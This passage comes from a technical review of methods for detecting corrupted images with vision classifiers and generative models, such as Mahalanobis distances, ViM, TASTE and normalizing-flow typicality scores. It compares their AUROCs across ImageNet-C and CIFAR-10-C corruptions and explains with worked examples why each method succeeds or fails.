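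The score falls when a corruption makes the features more typical. Bao and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings move closer together within each class as severity rises, which would lower the distance if the class means stayed in place. But the embeddings also seem to shift together, which would raise the distance. The formula alone does not determine which effect is larger for a given corruption.

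How well this distance works also depends on the network. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) compared existing scores on five kinds of shift, including corruptions. The last-layer Mahalanobis distance was the best score on average for a vision transformer but the third worst for a ResNet-50.

Using all the layers may help detect corruptions that a distance computed only at the last layer would miss. A classifier learns to discard texture and noise that don't help identify the object, so earlier layers may retain traces of a corruption that the last layer has lost. *One Model, Many Behaviors* offers a similar explanation for why a method that uses intermediate features was unusually reliable on images that differ from ImageNet in simple ways, such as handwritten digits. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the paper's comparison didn't include ImageNet-C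 corruptions.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They computed the Mahalanobis distance of the class token after the first block, after the last layer, and as an equally weighted average over all layers. Equal weights avoid the need for examples of out-of-distribution images, which the original method uses to learn the layer weights. For all four corruptions they tested (defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness, at severity 5), the average separated corrupted from clean images better than the last layer alone.

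The first block alone does not explain this success, because its distance ranked snowy and brightened images as more normal than clean ones. The ranking may occur because the class token mostly reflects the image's overall tone after a single layer, and both corruptions make images paler and more alike.

The average can tolerate a misleading layer because a corrupted image can push the distance far above its usual value but never below zero. On the training images, the distance to an image's own class mean averages exactly d (768 for ViT-Base) at every layer. In an average over twelve layers, a layer at zero instead of 768 lowers the result by 64, while a layer at ten times the usual value raises it by 576. A very large distance at one layer therefore outweighs distances that are too small at several others.

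The **nearest-neighbour** method stores the features of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the K-th nearest of them. It needs no labels and does not assume that every class has the same spread. But it does require choosing K, which *One Model, Many Behaviors* selected from values between 50 and 1,000 using a validation set that included out-of-distribution images.

Nearest neighbours uses an ordinary distance, which treats all directions alike. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, a shift of 1 counts equally in both directions. Nearest neighbours is therefore much less sensitive than the Mahalanobis distance to a small, systematic shift in a direction where clean features hardly vary.

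### ViM: combining features and logits

*ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), short for virtual-logit matching, combines information from the features and the logits because some unfamiliar images stand out only in the features and others only in the logits. The method adds one artificial class, whose logit grows as the features become more unusual.

1. Move the origin of the feature space to o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a generalised matrix inverse. In the new coordinates the classifier has no constant term.
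2. Find the D directions in which the training features are largest on average. These are the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X holds one training image's shifted features. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) uses D = 512 for 768 features, which leaves 256 directions.
3. Measure the length of the new image's features in the remaining directions. This length, ‖Rᵀ(h − o)‖, is called the residual, and the columns of R are the remaining eigenvectors.
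4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get the virtual logit v. The constant is the average maximum logit of the training images divided by their average residual, so v and the real logits have a similar scale.
5. Include v in the softmax. The score is the probability of the artificial class, exp(v) / [exp(v) + Σ_k exp(z_k)].

Wang and colleagues note that this score ranks images in the same order as v − log Σ_k exp(z_k), which is the virtual logit plus the energy score. If the clean image in the example has v = 8, its ViM score is about 0.50. If the mildly damaged image, with logits (7, 2, 1), also has v = 8, its score is 0.73, purely because its logits are lower. The damaged image would score 0.95 with v = 10 and 0.27 with v = 6. With v = 6, ViM would rate it as more normal than the clean image, although the energy score alone ranks the two correctly.

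ViM did worse than energy alone on three of the four corruptions that Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested on a vision transformer, with Gaussian noise the exception. Adding the residual seems to have hurt detection on the other three. The residual can also be used as a score without the logits, as in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025).

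The original argument for ViM also applies less well to ViT-Base. Wang and colleagues observed that a classifier with more features than classes must lose information when it computes the logits, because some changes in the features don't alter any logit. This is true of a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes. ViT-Base has only 768 features, so its 1,000 logits can in principle preserve all the information in them. Information is lost later, when a score such as energy reduces the logits to one number.

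Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried another way of combining information. They computed several scores for each of 45,000 held-out clean images, kept the images that the network classified correctly, and fitted a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions to their scores. A new image counts as anomalous if its combination of scores is improbable under this mixture. The method can therefore flag both unusually low and unusually high scores, which a single threshold cannot do.

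### What the scores need and what they cost

Guille-Escuret and colleagues measured the times below for a vision transformer on one graphics processor. The unit is one forward pass, the computation that classifies the image, and every time includes that pass. The storage figures follow from the formulas for ViT-Base, using the number of classes and training images in standard ImageNet.

| Score | Preparation | Numbers to store | Time per image |
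|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy | None | None | 1.01 |
| GradNorm | None | None | 2.28 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | Class means and a covariance matrix from labelled training images | 1.4 million | 1.23 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | The same at every layer | 16 million | 1.23 |
| Nearest neighbours | Features of the training images | about 1 billion | not measured |
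| ViM | Residual directions and α from training images | 0.2 million | 3.64 |

Even the 16 million numbers for all layers amount to less than a fifth of ViT-Base's 86 million parameters. Nearest neighbours needs far more storage, about 4 gigabytes at four bytes per number, unless it keeps only a sample of the training images.

The times for GradNorm and ViM probably depend more on the software than on the methods. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) describes GradNorm as needing a full backward pass, which computes gradients through the whole network. Huang and colleagues needed gradients only for the last layer, and the product formula above needs no backward pass. ViM's projection onto 256 directions takes about 200,000 multiplications, compared with 768,000 for the final linear map, so it should add very little time.

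Measurements on another network also suggest that a score's running time depends on the software. In *TASTE*, Kozyra and Reinert (2026) timed several scores on a ResNet-50 and report about 6 milliseconds per image for the softmax and energy scores, 96 for nearest neighbours, 105 for ViM and 138 for the Mahalanobis distance. Their Mahalanobis detector took about 23 times as long as the softmax score, whereas Guille-Escuret and colleagues' version added less than a quarter to the time of the forward pass.

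The combined detector of Guille-Escuret and colleagues takes 11.5 times as long as a forward pass when it uses eight scores. It takes only 1.25 times as long when it uses five that need little computation: maximum softmax probability, maximum logit, energy and two Mahalanobis distances.

### Score designs from 2026 tested on corruptions

Several recent methods edit the features before computing a score such as energy. Guglielmo and Masana show why two of them, ASH-S and SCALE, fail on vision transformers. Both multiply features by e^r, where r is the sum of all the features divided by the sum of the largest ones. In a ResNet the features are never negative, so r is at least 1 and the factor always enlarges them. A vision transformer's features can be negative, so r can fall below 0, and the factor then shrinks them. For example, if the features are (3, 2, −1, −5) and the method counts the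 first two as the largest, r is −1/5 and the factor is about 0.82.

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), does not use this ratio. It sorts the features of each training image by size and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile. For a new image, it replaces the largest feature with the largest reference value, the second largest with the second, and so on. If the profile is (4, 1, 0, −2), the features (2, 5, −3, 0) become (1, 4, −2, 0). The detector then applies the final linear map to the edited features and computes the energy.

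RAS improved the detection of unfamiliar objects on ViT-B/16, but Guglielmo and Masana tested it on corruptions in CIFAR-10-C only to check that the editing does not reduce accuracy. They also ran a benchmark that counts images with covariate shift as in-distribution. The design of RAS gives some reason to doubt that it would help flag corruptions. It gives every image the same set of feature values in a different order, which removes the effect of any corruption that changes the values but not their order before the detector computes the score.

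Kozyra and Reinert did test corruption detection. Their score, TASTE, combines the classifier with a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned what training images look like:

TASTE(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here x is the image and f(x) is the probability of the predicted class. The gradient ∇f(x) gives the effect of each pixel value on that probability, and Δf(x) is the sum of the corresponding second derivatives. The diffusion model estimates ∇log p(x), the direction that would make the image more typical of the training data. In theory the score averages zero over the training distribution, but the diffusion model is imperfect, so Kozyra and Reinert subtract the average they measure on held-out training data.

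TASTE responds to a shift only if the shift moves images in a direction that changes the classifier's output. Kozyra and Reinert showed this with two-dimensional points and a network trained to predict the difference between the coordinates. Raising both coordinates by the same amount left the prediction error and TASTE almost unchanged. A shift of the same length that changed the difference raised both. The two shifts lowered the probability of the points under the training distribution by about the same amount.

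On CIFAR-10-C, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier, TASTE reached an average AUROC of about 62%, roughly level with energy. Its ImageNet tests used adversarial perturbations and unfamiliar images, not corruptions, and omitted the second-derivative term because estimating it for 1,000 classes took too much computation. Matching energy on CIFAR-10-C is a modest result for a score that also needs a diffusion model, but TASTE is not quite meant for shift detection. A corruption that does not affect the prediction should have little effect on the score, so TASTE is better suited to finding harmful shifts than every corrupted image.

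## How well do these scores separate each corruption from clean images?

At severity 5, the best score for a vision transformer separates Gaussian noise and defocus blur from clean images almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 99.7%, but reaches only 86.3% on brightness. Softmax confidence does worse on all three, with AUROCs ranging from 88.8% on blur to 62.8% on brightness. The AUROCs below for JPEG compression and fog come from a convolutional network on small images, where none of the six scores tested exceeds 56% on JPEG.

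### Four corruptions, two networks

Guille-Escuret and colleagues built a benchmark called BROAD because most detection research tests only one kind of shift, unfamiliar classes. Its twelve datasets cover unfamiliar classes, adversarial attacks, computer-generated images, corruptions, and images with objects from several classes. The corruptions are defocus blur, Gaussian noise, snow and brightness from ImageNet-C. All are at severity 5, where classifiers are least accurate and detection is therefore most useful.

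The benchmark compares 17 existing scores on a vision transformer and a ResNet-50, which classify 85.3% and 74.2% of clean images correctly. None of the scores uses corrupted images for training. The table gives the AUROC for nine of the scores. DICE computes the energy score after removing the less important weights from the final linear map.

| ViT / ResNet-50 (%) | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise | Snow | Brightness |
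|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Accuracy* | 42.1 / 15.0 | 42.9 / 5.7 | 56.8 / 15.6 | 76.1 / 55.6 |
| Softmax confidence | 88.8 / 94.1 | 85.7 / 94.9 | 77.1 / 87.6 | 62.8 / 70.3 |
| Maximum logit | 94.2 / 96.5 | 91.0 / 97.7 | 83.2 / 93.8 | 66.0 / 75.5 |
| Energy | 94.5 / 96.6 | 91.2 / 97.9 | 83.5 / 94.3 | 66.1 / 75.8 |
| GradNorm | 99.0 / 98.0 | 88.3 / 97.0 | 83.2 / 90.1 | 69.5 / 72.5 |
| DICE | 96.6 / 97.8 | 80.9 / 98.1 | 87.1 / 93.5 | 82.1 / 76.2 |
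| ViM | 82.0 / 83.9 | 91.9 / 97.1 | 81.5 / 94.2 | 63.8 / 72.8 |
| Mahalanobis, first block | 41.0 / 46.4 | 62.5 / 98.3 | 7.0 / 88.7 | 15.4 / 72.7 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 82.3 / 68.9 | 97.2 / 96.4 | 85.1 / 78.7 | 68.6 / 57.0 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.7 / 92.9 | 99.99 / 99.5 | 96.1 / 91.3 | 86.3 / 74.0 |

If the threshold is set to flag 5% of clean images, a score with an AUROC of 86.3% detects only about 46% of corrupted images. The figure is about 80% at an AUROC of 96.1% and about 12% at 62.8%. These conversions are rough because they assume that the scores of clean and corrupted images follow normal distributions with the same spread, and real scores are not exactly normal.

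### Softmax confidence follows the accuracy lost

The vision transformer loses 43 points of accuracy under blur, 42 under noise, 28 under snow and 9 under brightness. The AUROC of softmax confidence falls in the same order. ResNet-50 loses more accuracy under every corruption (59, 69, 59 and 19 points, respectively), and softmax confidence detects every corruption better on ResNet-50 than on the vision transformer. The correlation between points lost and AUROC is about 0.96 across the eight combinations of network and corruption.

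A more robust classifier therefore makes corruptions harder to detect from its output. For corruptions, 15 of the 17 scores have a higher average AUROC on ResNet-50 than on the vision transformer. The exceptions are the Mahalanobis distances at the last layer and over all layers. This differs from the general pattern Guille-Escuret and colleagues observe, in which detection works better on the vision transformer.

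Softmax confidence does more than pick out the images that the classifier gets wrong. Consider a perfect error detector, which gives a score of 1 to every misclassified image and 0 to every other image. Let e be the error rate on clean images and e′ the error rate on corrupted ones. A corrupted image scores higher than a clean one with probability e′(1 − e), and the two tie with probability e′e + (1 − e′)(1 − e). Counting each tie as one half gives

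AUROC = e′(1 − e) + ½[e′e + (1 − e′)(1 − e)] = ½ + ½(e′ − e)

The AUROC of a perfect error detector is thus 50% plus half the number of accuracy points lost to the corruption. For the vision transformer, this is 71.6% on blur, 71.2% on noise, 64.2% on snow and 54.6% on brightness. Softmax confidence scores 8 to 17 points higher on each. It must therefore also differ between clean and corrupted images that are both classified correctly or both misclassified, most likely because the classifier becomes less confident about many corrupted images that it still gets right.

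### What the other layers add

For the vision transformer, the Mahalanobis distance averaged over all layers has the highest AUROC of the 17 scores on all four corruptions. Its largest advantage over softmax confidence is on brightness, where it reaches 86.3% compared with 62.8%. Brightness lowers the classifier's accuracy by only nine points, so its output changes little even though its internal features clearly change.

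Much of this signal probably comes from the middle of the network. On brightness, the distance at the first block has an AUROC of 15.4% and the distance at the last layer 68.6%, so neither explains the average's result. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* compared clean and shifted images at each of the twelve blocks of a ViT-B/16 and found the best separation at blocks 3 to 7. It used the class tokens of 10,000 clean images and 10,000 shifted ones, and calculated three standard measures of how clearly the two groups form separate clusters. The shifted sets included ImageNet-C with its corruptions mixed together, so the best block for a particular corruption could be outside this range.

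The all-layer distance is weaker on unfamiliar classes, where it reaches 89.2%, compared with 97.4% for the last layer alone. On images that show objects of several classes, its AUROC is 26.1%, which means it usually ranks them as more normal than ordinary photographs. On another network, ResNet-50, it averages 89.4% over the four corruptions, slightly below energy at 91.1%. For the vision transformer, Guille-Escuret and colleagues used only the class token and ignored the patch vectors, which might hold further traces of a corruption.

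Some scores that use only the last layer do well on particular corruptions. GradNorm reaches 99.0% on blur, ten points above softmax confidence, but only 88.3% on noise. DICE reaches 82.1% on brightness, compared with 66.1% for energy, but does worse than energy on noise. On unfamiliar classes, DICE is close to chance at 55.7%, while energy reaches 95.5%. How well a score detects unfamiliar classes is therefore a poor predictor of how well it detects corrupted images.

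Combining scores did not solve this problem. Guille-Escuret and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to eight scores, including the all-layer distance. The mixture reaches 92.1% on snow and 79.1% on brightness, but the all-layer distance alone does better by four points on snow and seven on brightness. The other seven scores respond weakly to these corruptions and seem to dilute the all-layer distance, which responds strongly. However, the mixture is more consistent across all five kinds of shift, with an average AUROC of 84.4%, compared with 73.8% for the all-layer distance.

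### Strong signals in the wrong direction

The Mahalanobis distance at the first block has an AUROC of 7.0% on snow, so a snowy image has a smaller distance than a clean one in 93% of pairs. This is a stronger separation than any score based on the logits achieves on snow. Reversing the sign of the distance would raise the AUROC from 7.0% to 93.0% on snow and from 15.4% to 84.6% on brightness.

The same reversal would lower the AUROC on noise from 62.5% to 37.5%. Noise tends to push the first-block features away from the class means, while snow and brightness pull them closer, so no single sign works for all three. Flagging both unusually small and unusually large distances would catch many snowy images, but it would split the permitted false alarms between the two ends.

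The mixture model can flag unusually low values, but Guille-Escuret and colleagues left the first-block distance out of it. They chose scores partly by how well they identify classification errors on clean images, and the first-block distance was close to chance at this. Their rule uses no corrupted images, which keeps the test fair, but it also excludes a score that responds strongly to snow.

The direction of a score can also depend on the network. On ResNet-50, the first-block distance ranks snow correctly, with an AUROC of 88.7%. The length of the logit vector, another of the 17 scores, has AUROCs between 67% and 90% on ResNet-50 but between 36% and 42% on the vision transformer. A developer who chose the direction on one network and then switched to the other would have a detector that performs worse than chance.

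### JPEG, fog and the other corruptions

BROAD leaves out eleven of the fifteen corruptions, including JPEG and fog. Kozyra and Reinert tested all fifteen in 2026, but on CIFAR-10-C with a ResNet-18. The table orders the corruptions by the AUROC of the energy score. ODIN is a variant of softmax confidence that rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it.

| Corruption (AUROC, %) | Softmax | Energy | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | TASTE |
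|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 53.2 | 53.9 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 54.3 | 53.7 |
| Pixelate | 54.1 | 54.8 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 53.8 | 54.9 |
| JPEG compression | 55.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 55.2 |
| Defocus blur | 58.0 | 57.6 | 58.6 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 58.4 |
| Elastic transform | 60.3 | 60.9 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| Shot noise | 59.9 | 61.0 | 43.7 | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Snow | 61.0 | 61.6 | 48.7 | 58.4 | 60.3 | 61.7 |
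| Frost | 60.9 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 57.0 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| Fog | 62.2 | 63.6 | 68.8 | 53.5 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Motion blur | 63.0 | 64.1 | 62.4 | 61.0 | 64.5 | 63.7 |
| Zoom blur | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 63.4 | 65.1 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Glass blur | 67.5 | 71.0 | 54.6 | 64.2 | 67.9 | 67.3 |
| Contrast | 69.5 | 72.1 | 80.2 | 58.4 | 66.5 | 68.5 |
| Impulse noise | 70.2 | 73.1 | 47.8 | 72.3 | 72.6 | 68.1 |

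Brightness, pixelate and JPEG are the hardest corruptions to detect with energy, softmax confidence, nearest neighbours and TASTE. They also reduce ViT-B/16's accuracy the least on ImageNet-C at severity 5. This agreement across two networks and datasets suggests that the ranking is not specific to ResNet-18. With the Mahalanobis distance, JPEG is the hardest to detect, at 51.7%, followed by pixelate, fog and brightness.

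The values in this table are weak evidence about ImageNet-C, because they combine all severities and CIFAR-10-C uses much milder JPEG compression. Results can also change greatly with the network and the dataset. On Gaussian noise, Energy has an AUROC of 65.1% in this table and 91.2% with the vision transformer in BROAD, while ODIN has 44.0% and 94.0%.

TASTE performs almost the same as energy on most corruptions. It is about one point better on fog and five points worse on impulse noise. The two are within a point of each other on JPEG, so the extra information from TASTE's diffusion model does not help there.

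BROAD's results suggest that softmax confidence would detect JPEG compression, pixelate and fog at severity 5 with an AUROC of roughly 68% to 70% on ViT-B/16. Each of these corruptions lowers the model's accuracy by 16 to 18 points. The estimate interpolates between two results in BROAD, where the AUROC is 62.8% for a 9-point drop in accuracy and 70.3% for a 19-point drop. If scores are normally distributed and 5% of clean images are wrongly flagged, a detector with the estimated AUROC would catch about one JPEG-compressed image in six. The estimate assumes that the link between accuracy and confidence holds for corruptions outside BROAD. It does not apply to scores computed from earlier layers, which can change even when accuracy barely does.

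### From severity 1 to severity 5

BROAD tests only severity 5, so the table below uses a simple model to illustrate how detection could change at lower severities. This again assumes that both groups of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, and that a corruption raises the mean score in proportion to its severity. If the means differ by δ standard deviations, the AUROC is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function. BROAD's AUROC gives δ at severity 5, and δ is proportionally smaller at lower severities. Only the severity 5 column contains measured values.

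| Corruption and score (AUROC, %) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, Mahalanobis over all layers | 77.2 | 93.2 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 99.99 | 93.8 |
| Snow, Mahalanobis over all layers | 63.8 | 76.0 | 85.6 | 92.1 | 96.1 | 82.7 |
| Brightness, softmax confidence | 52.6 | 55.2 | 57.8 | 60.3 | 62.8 | 57.7 |

The AUROC cannot exceed 100%, so for corruptions that are easy to detect, it rises quickly at low severities and then levels off. For harder ones, it rises slowly throughout. With this model, noise at severity 2 is easier to detect than snow at severity 4. Snow's mean AUROC, 82.7%, is well above its value at severity 1 and well below its value at severity 5.

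Feature measurements suggest that the model's predictions for mild corruptions may be too pessimistic. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* computed the average features of clean images and of ImageNet-C images at each severity, then measured the cosine distance between the clean average and each corrupted average. The distance is zero when two averages point in the same direction. The table also includes ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renderings of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-V2, a new set of photographs collected in the same way as the original validation set.

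| Images compared with clean ImageNet | Distance at block 6 | Distance at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.004 | 0.015 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.037 | 0.344 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 1 | 0.071 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 2 | 0.065 | 0.229 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 3 | 0.067 | 0.255 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 4 | 0.069 | 0.300 |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 0.074 | 0.383 |

At the last layer, the distance from clean photographs rises steadily with severity but less than doubles between severity 1 and severity 5. It would grow at least fivefold if the shift were proportional to severity. At block 6, the distance hardly changes, and it is lower at severity 2 than at severity 1. Even the mildest corruptions are about twice as far from clean photographs as paintings and sketches are at block 6, but at the last layer these corruptions are closer than the paintings and sketches.

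Block 6 may be very sensitive to fine detail, which even mild corruptions disturb. The extra JPEG compression in the released ImageNet-C files could also produce a large distance at severity 1 and little change afterwards, because all five severities share it. Measuring again with clean images saved in the same way would show how much of the distance comes from the compression.

These distances are between averages over all fifteen corruptions, so shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. They also don't measure how much individual images vary around the average. A distance of 0.07 may therefore correspond to almost perfect or very poor detection.

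### What an average hides

If every corruption contributes the same number of images and all are compared with the same clean images, the AUROC for the mixture equals the mean of the separate AUROCs. The overall AUROC can therefore be high even when the detector fails on one corruption. For example, a detector that scores 100% on fourteen corruptions and 50% on JPEG compression, which is no better than chance, has an overall AUROC of 96.7%.

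The mean AUROC also depends on which corruptions a benchmark includes. For the vision transformer, softmax confidence averages 78.6% on the four corruptions in BROAD and would average 83.9% without brightness. If JPEG, pixelate and fog have AUROCs of about 69%, adding them to the original four would lower the average to about 74%.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* gives one overall result per score for ImageNet-C, using ViT-B/16 and all fifteen corruptions. FPR95 here is the share of clean images that a detector flags when its threshold catches 95% of the corrupted ones. The last three methods in the table were not described earlier. Local outlier factor compares the density of images around a given image in feature space with the density around its neighbours. PaDiM fits a statistical model to the features of normal images, and DisCoPatch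 trains a separate network to recognise shifted images.

| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 74.7 | 70.7 |
| Energy | 73.7 | 87.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 75.0 | 72.5 |
| ViM | 76.3 | 78.0 |
| Local outlier factor | 84.3 | 42.5 |
| PaDiM | 85.6 | 33.7 |
| DisCoPatch | 77.7 | 45.9 |

The average AUROCs of the first five scores differ by less than three points, but scores with similar averages can differ widely on individual corruptions. On BROAD's four corruptions, ViM and softmax confidence average 79.8% and 78.6%, but ViM is seven points worse on blur and six points better on noise.

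FPR95 depends more than AUROC on the hardest corruptions. Each corruption makes up 6.7% of the mixture, so a detector that misses every JPEG-compressed image cannot detect 95% of the corrupted images. Reaching 95% requires a lower threshold, which also flags more clean images. DisCoPatch has a much lower FPR95 than ViM although their AUROCs are almost equal, perhaps because it misses fewer of the hardest images but separates the easier ones from clean images less well.

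Some differences between benchmarks come from the software or its settings. ASH, one of the methods that edit features before computing the energy, has an AUROC of 50.1% on ImageNet-C in the 2026 comparison. In BROAD, it gives identical results to energy on the vision transformer, with an average of 83.8%. The choice of corruptions cannot plausibly explain this gap, since energy falls only from 83.8% in BROAD to 73.7% in the 2026 comparison.

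An average AUROC close to 100% limits how low the AUROC on any single corruption can be. S-PUNA, a detector from the same 2026 paper, reached an overall AUROC of 99.67%. It was trained on block 6 features from 1,000 clean images and an unlabelled pool of 14,000, half of them from ImageNet-C. Even if JPEG accounted for the entire 0.33-point shortfall, the AUROC on JPEG would be at least 100 − 15 × 0.33, or about 95%. A detector can therefore use the features of a vision transformer to distinguish the JPEG files in ImageNet-C from clean photographs. However, S-PUNA was trained partly on corrupted images, and it may partly have detected the extra compression that all ImageNet-C files share.

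## Can a model of the pixels catch what the classifier misses?

A model of the pixels can detect damage that barely affects a classifier, but no single score from such a model works well for all fifteen corruptions. The most obvious score, the probability the model assigns to the image, detects strong noise almost perfectly but ranks most other corrupted images as more normal than clean ones.

Generative detectors learn what clean images look like without using class labels, so their training doesn't reward discarding texture that is useless for identifying an object. Most of them also compute their score without the classifier. TASTE, the score from Kozyra and Reinert, does use the classifier, so it can miss a shift that doesn't affect the prediction.

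### Likelihood from a normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a network that turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z through a series of reversible steps. Training adjusts the steps until z roughly follows a standard normal distribution for the training images. Because every step is reversible, the flow gives the exact log-likelihood of an image under the model:

log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

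The first term measures how likely z is under the normal distribution. The second measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. The detection score is −log p(x), so less probable images are treated as more anomalous.

The second term gives smoother images a higher likelihood. Suppose a flow predicts each colour value from its neighbours, and the actual values differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of 0.1. The flow has to multiply these differences by 10 to reach a standard deviation of 1, which adds log 10 = 2.3 per value to the log-likelihood. If blur halves the differences and the flow adapts to the smoother surroundings, it multiplies by 20 and adds 3.0. Blur therefore raises this term by about 0.69 per value, or 8,500 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. Noise makes the differences larger and so lowers the term.

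*Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin et al., 2024) reviews two explanations from earlier research. One is that the design of flows favours correlations between neighbouring pixels over the content of the image. The other is that real images are typical samples rather than the most probable ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but this happens only about once in 38,000 attempts. Similarly, a perfectly smooth image can be more probable than any photograph even though it is unlike all of them.

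### Typicality

Typicality scores are meant to measure how ordinary an image is instead of how probable it is. In the original definition, a set of images is typical if its average negative log-likelihood is close to the entropy of the distribution. For a single image, Viviers and colleagues use the size of the gradient, ‖∇ₓ log p(x)‖, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood changes when the pixel values change. An image with a larger gradient counts as more anomalous. They also train their flows to keep this gradient small on clean images.

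In the simplified example, a value one standard deviation from its prediction has a gradient of 1/0.1 = 10 before blurring and 1/0.05 = 20 afterwards. Blur therefore raises both the likelihood and the gradient, while noise lowers both. This would make likelihood good at detecting noise and typicality good at detecting blur, but each score would rate images with the other corruption as more normal than clean ones.

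### CovariateFlow and the normalized score distance

Viviers and colleagues built a flow called CovariateFlow that models only the fine detail in an image:

1. Blur the image with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is one pixel. The result, x_L, contains the low frequencies, such as broad shapes and shading.
2. Subtract it from the image. The remainder, x_H = x − x_L, contains the high frequencies, such as edges, texture and noise.
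3. Use a flow to compute log p(x_H | x_L), the log-likelihood of the fine detail given the blurred image.

The flow has 16 coupling layers. Each layer leaves half of the values unchanged, in a checkerboard pattern, and uses them together with x_L to compute the transformation of the other half. The whole model has fewer than a million parameters, compared with 44 million for GLOW, an earlier flow that models the complete image.

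Conditioning the flow on the blurred image improves detection. On CIFAR-10-C, CovariateFlow has an average AUROC of 74.9% with the combined score described below. When the coupling layers don't receive the blurred image, the same kind of flow reaches 67.8% on whole images and at most 65.5% on fine detail.

The combined score, called the normalized score distance (NSD), adds two distances from the average clean image:

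NSD(x) = |log p(x) − μ_L| / σ_L + |g(x) − μ_T| / σ_T

Here g(x) is the size of the gradient, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity on clean images. For CovariateFlow, log p(x) is log p(x_H | x_L). Suppose clean images have a log-likelihood of 1,000 ± 100 and a gradient size of 50 ± 5. A blurred image with values of 1,200 and 60 scores 2 + 2 = 4, and so does a noisy image with values of 800 and 40.

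Taking absolute values lets the score flag both images but discards information. Suppose clean and corrupted log-likelihoods follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let X be the signed distance of a random clean image's log-likelihood from the clean mean, and Y the same distance for a random corrupted image. The corrupted image has the larger absolute distance when (Y − X)(Y + X) is positive. The two factors are independent, and each is positive with probability A, the AUROC of the signed score. The AUROC with absolute values is therefore A² + (1 − A)², so signed AUROCs of 90% and 10% both become 82%.

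### Results on ImageNet200-C

ImageNet200-C applies the fifteen corruptions to images from 200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. Viviers and colleagues trained their models only on clean images. The table lists the corruptions in order of CovariateFlow's average combined score. Its AUROCs are averages over the five severities, except in the severity 5 column.

| Corruption (AUROC, %) | CovariateFlow, likelihood | CovariateFlow, typicality | CovariateFlow, combined | CovariateFlow, combined, severity 5 | GLOW, combined | Diffusion |
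|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 26.4 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 54.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |
| Brightness | 38.7 | 57.8 | 54.9 | 54.6 | 53.0 | 33.2 |
| Frost | 19.1 | 64.3 | 60.6 | 63.2 | 41.1 | 46.8 |
| Pixelate | 15.4 | 69.8 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 43.7 | 48.0 |
| Shot noise | 70.6 | 30.2 | 67.5 | 96.1 | 83.2 | 73.3 |
| JPEG compression | 12.4 | 69.2 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 64.8 | 46.4 |
| Elastic transform | 10.9 | 71.0 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 51.4 | 51.5 |
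| Glass blur | 8.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 86.1 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 77.9 | 22.9 | 75.5 | 97.9 | 87.1 | 79.0 |
| Motion blur | 7.4 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 80.7 | 58.5 | 68.5 |
| Impulse noise | 82.0 | 20.2 | 77.0 | 99.3 | 87.7 | 79.9 |
| Zoom blur | 5.1 | 76.2 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 64.6 | 76.7 |
| Defocus blur | 4.9 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 87.3 | 67.6 | 80.6 |
| Fog | 2.3 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 89.5 | 71.3 | 79.7 |
| Contrast | 0.3 | 84.4 | 91.4 | 94.4 | 92.7 | 74.6 |
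| Mean | 25.5 | 61.8 | 72.3 | 80.0 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

Likelihood and typicality fail on different corruptions, as the simplified example predicts. Likelihood ranks only the three kinds of noise correctly, while typicality ranks every corruption correctly except those three. The combined score is above 50% on average for all fifteen corruptions.

JPEG compression strongly affects the likelihood. Compressed images are usually more probable than clean ones, so reversing the sign would raise the AUROC from 12.4% to 87.6%. Using the absolute distance instead would give about 78% under the normal model, but the combined score reaches only 69.3%. Adding the weaker gradient signal may account for part of the remaining loss. JPEG detection also hardly improves with severity, rising from 69.2% at severity 1 to 71.1% at severity 5.

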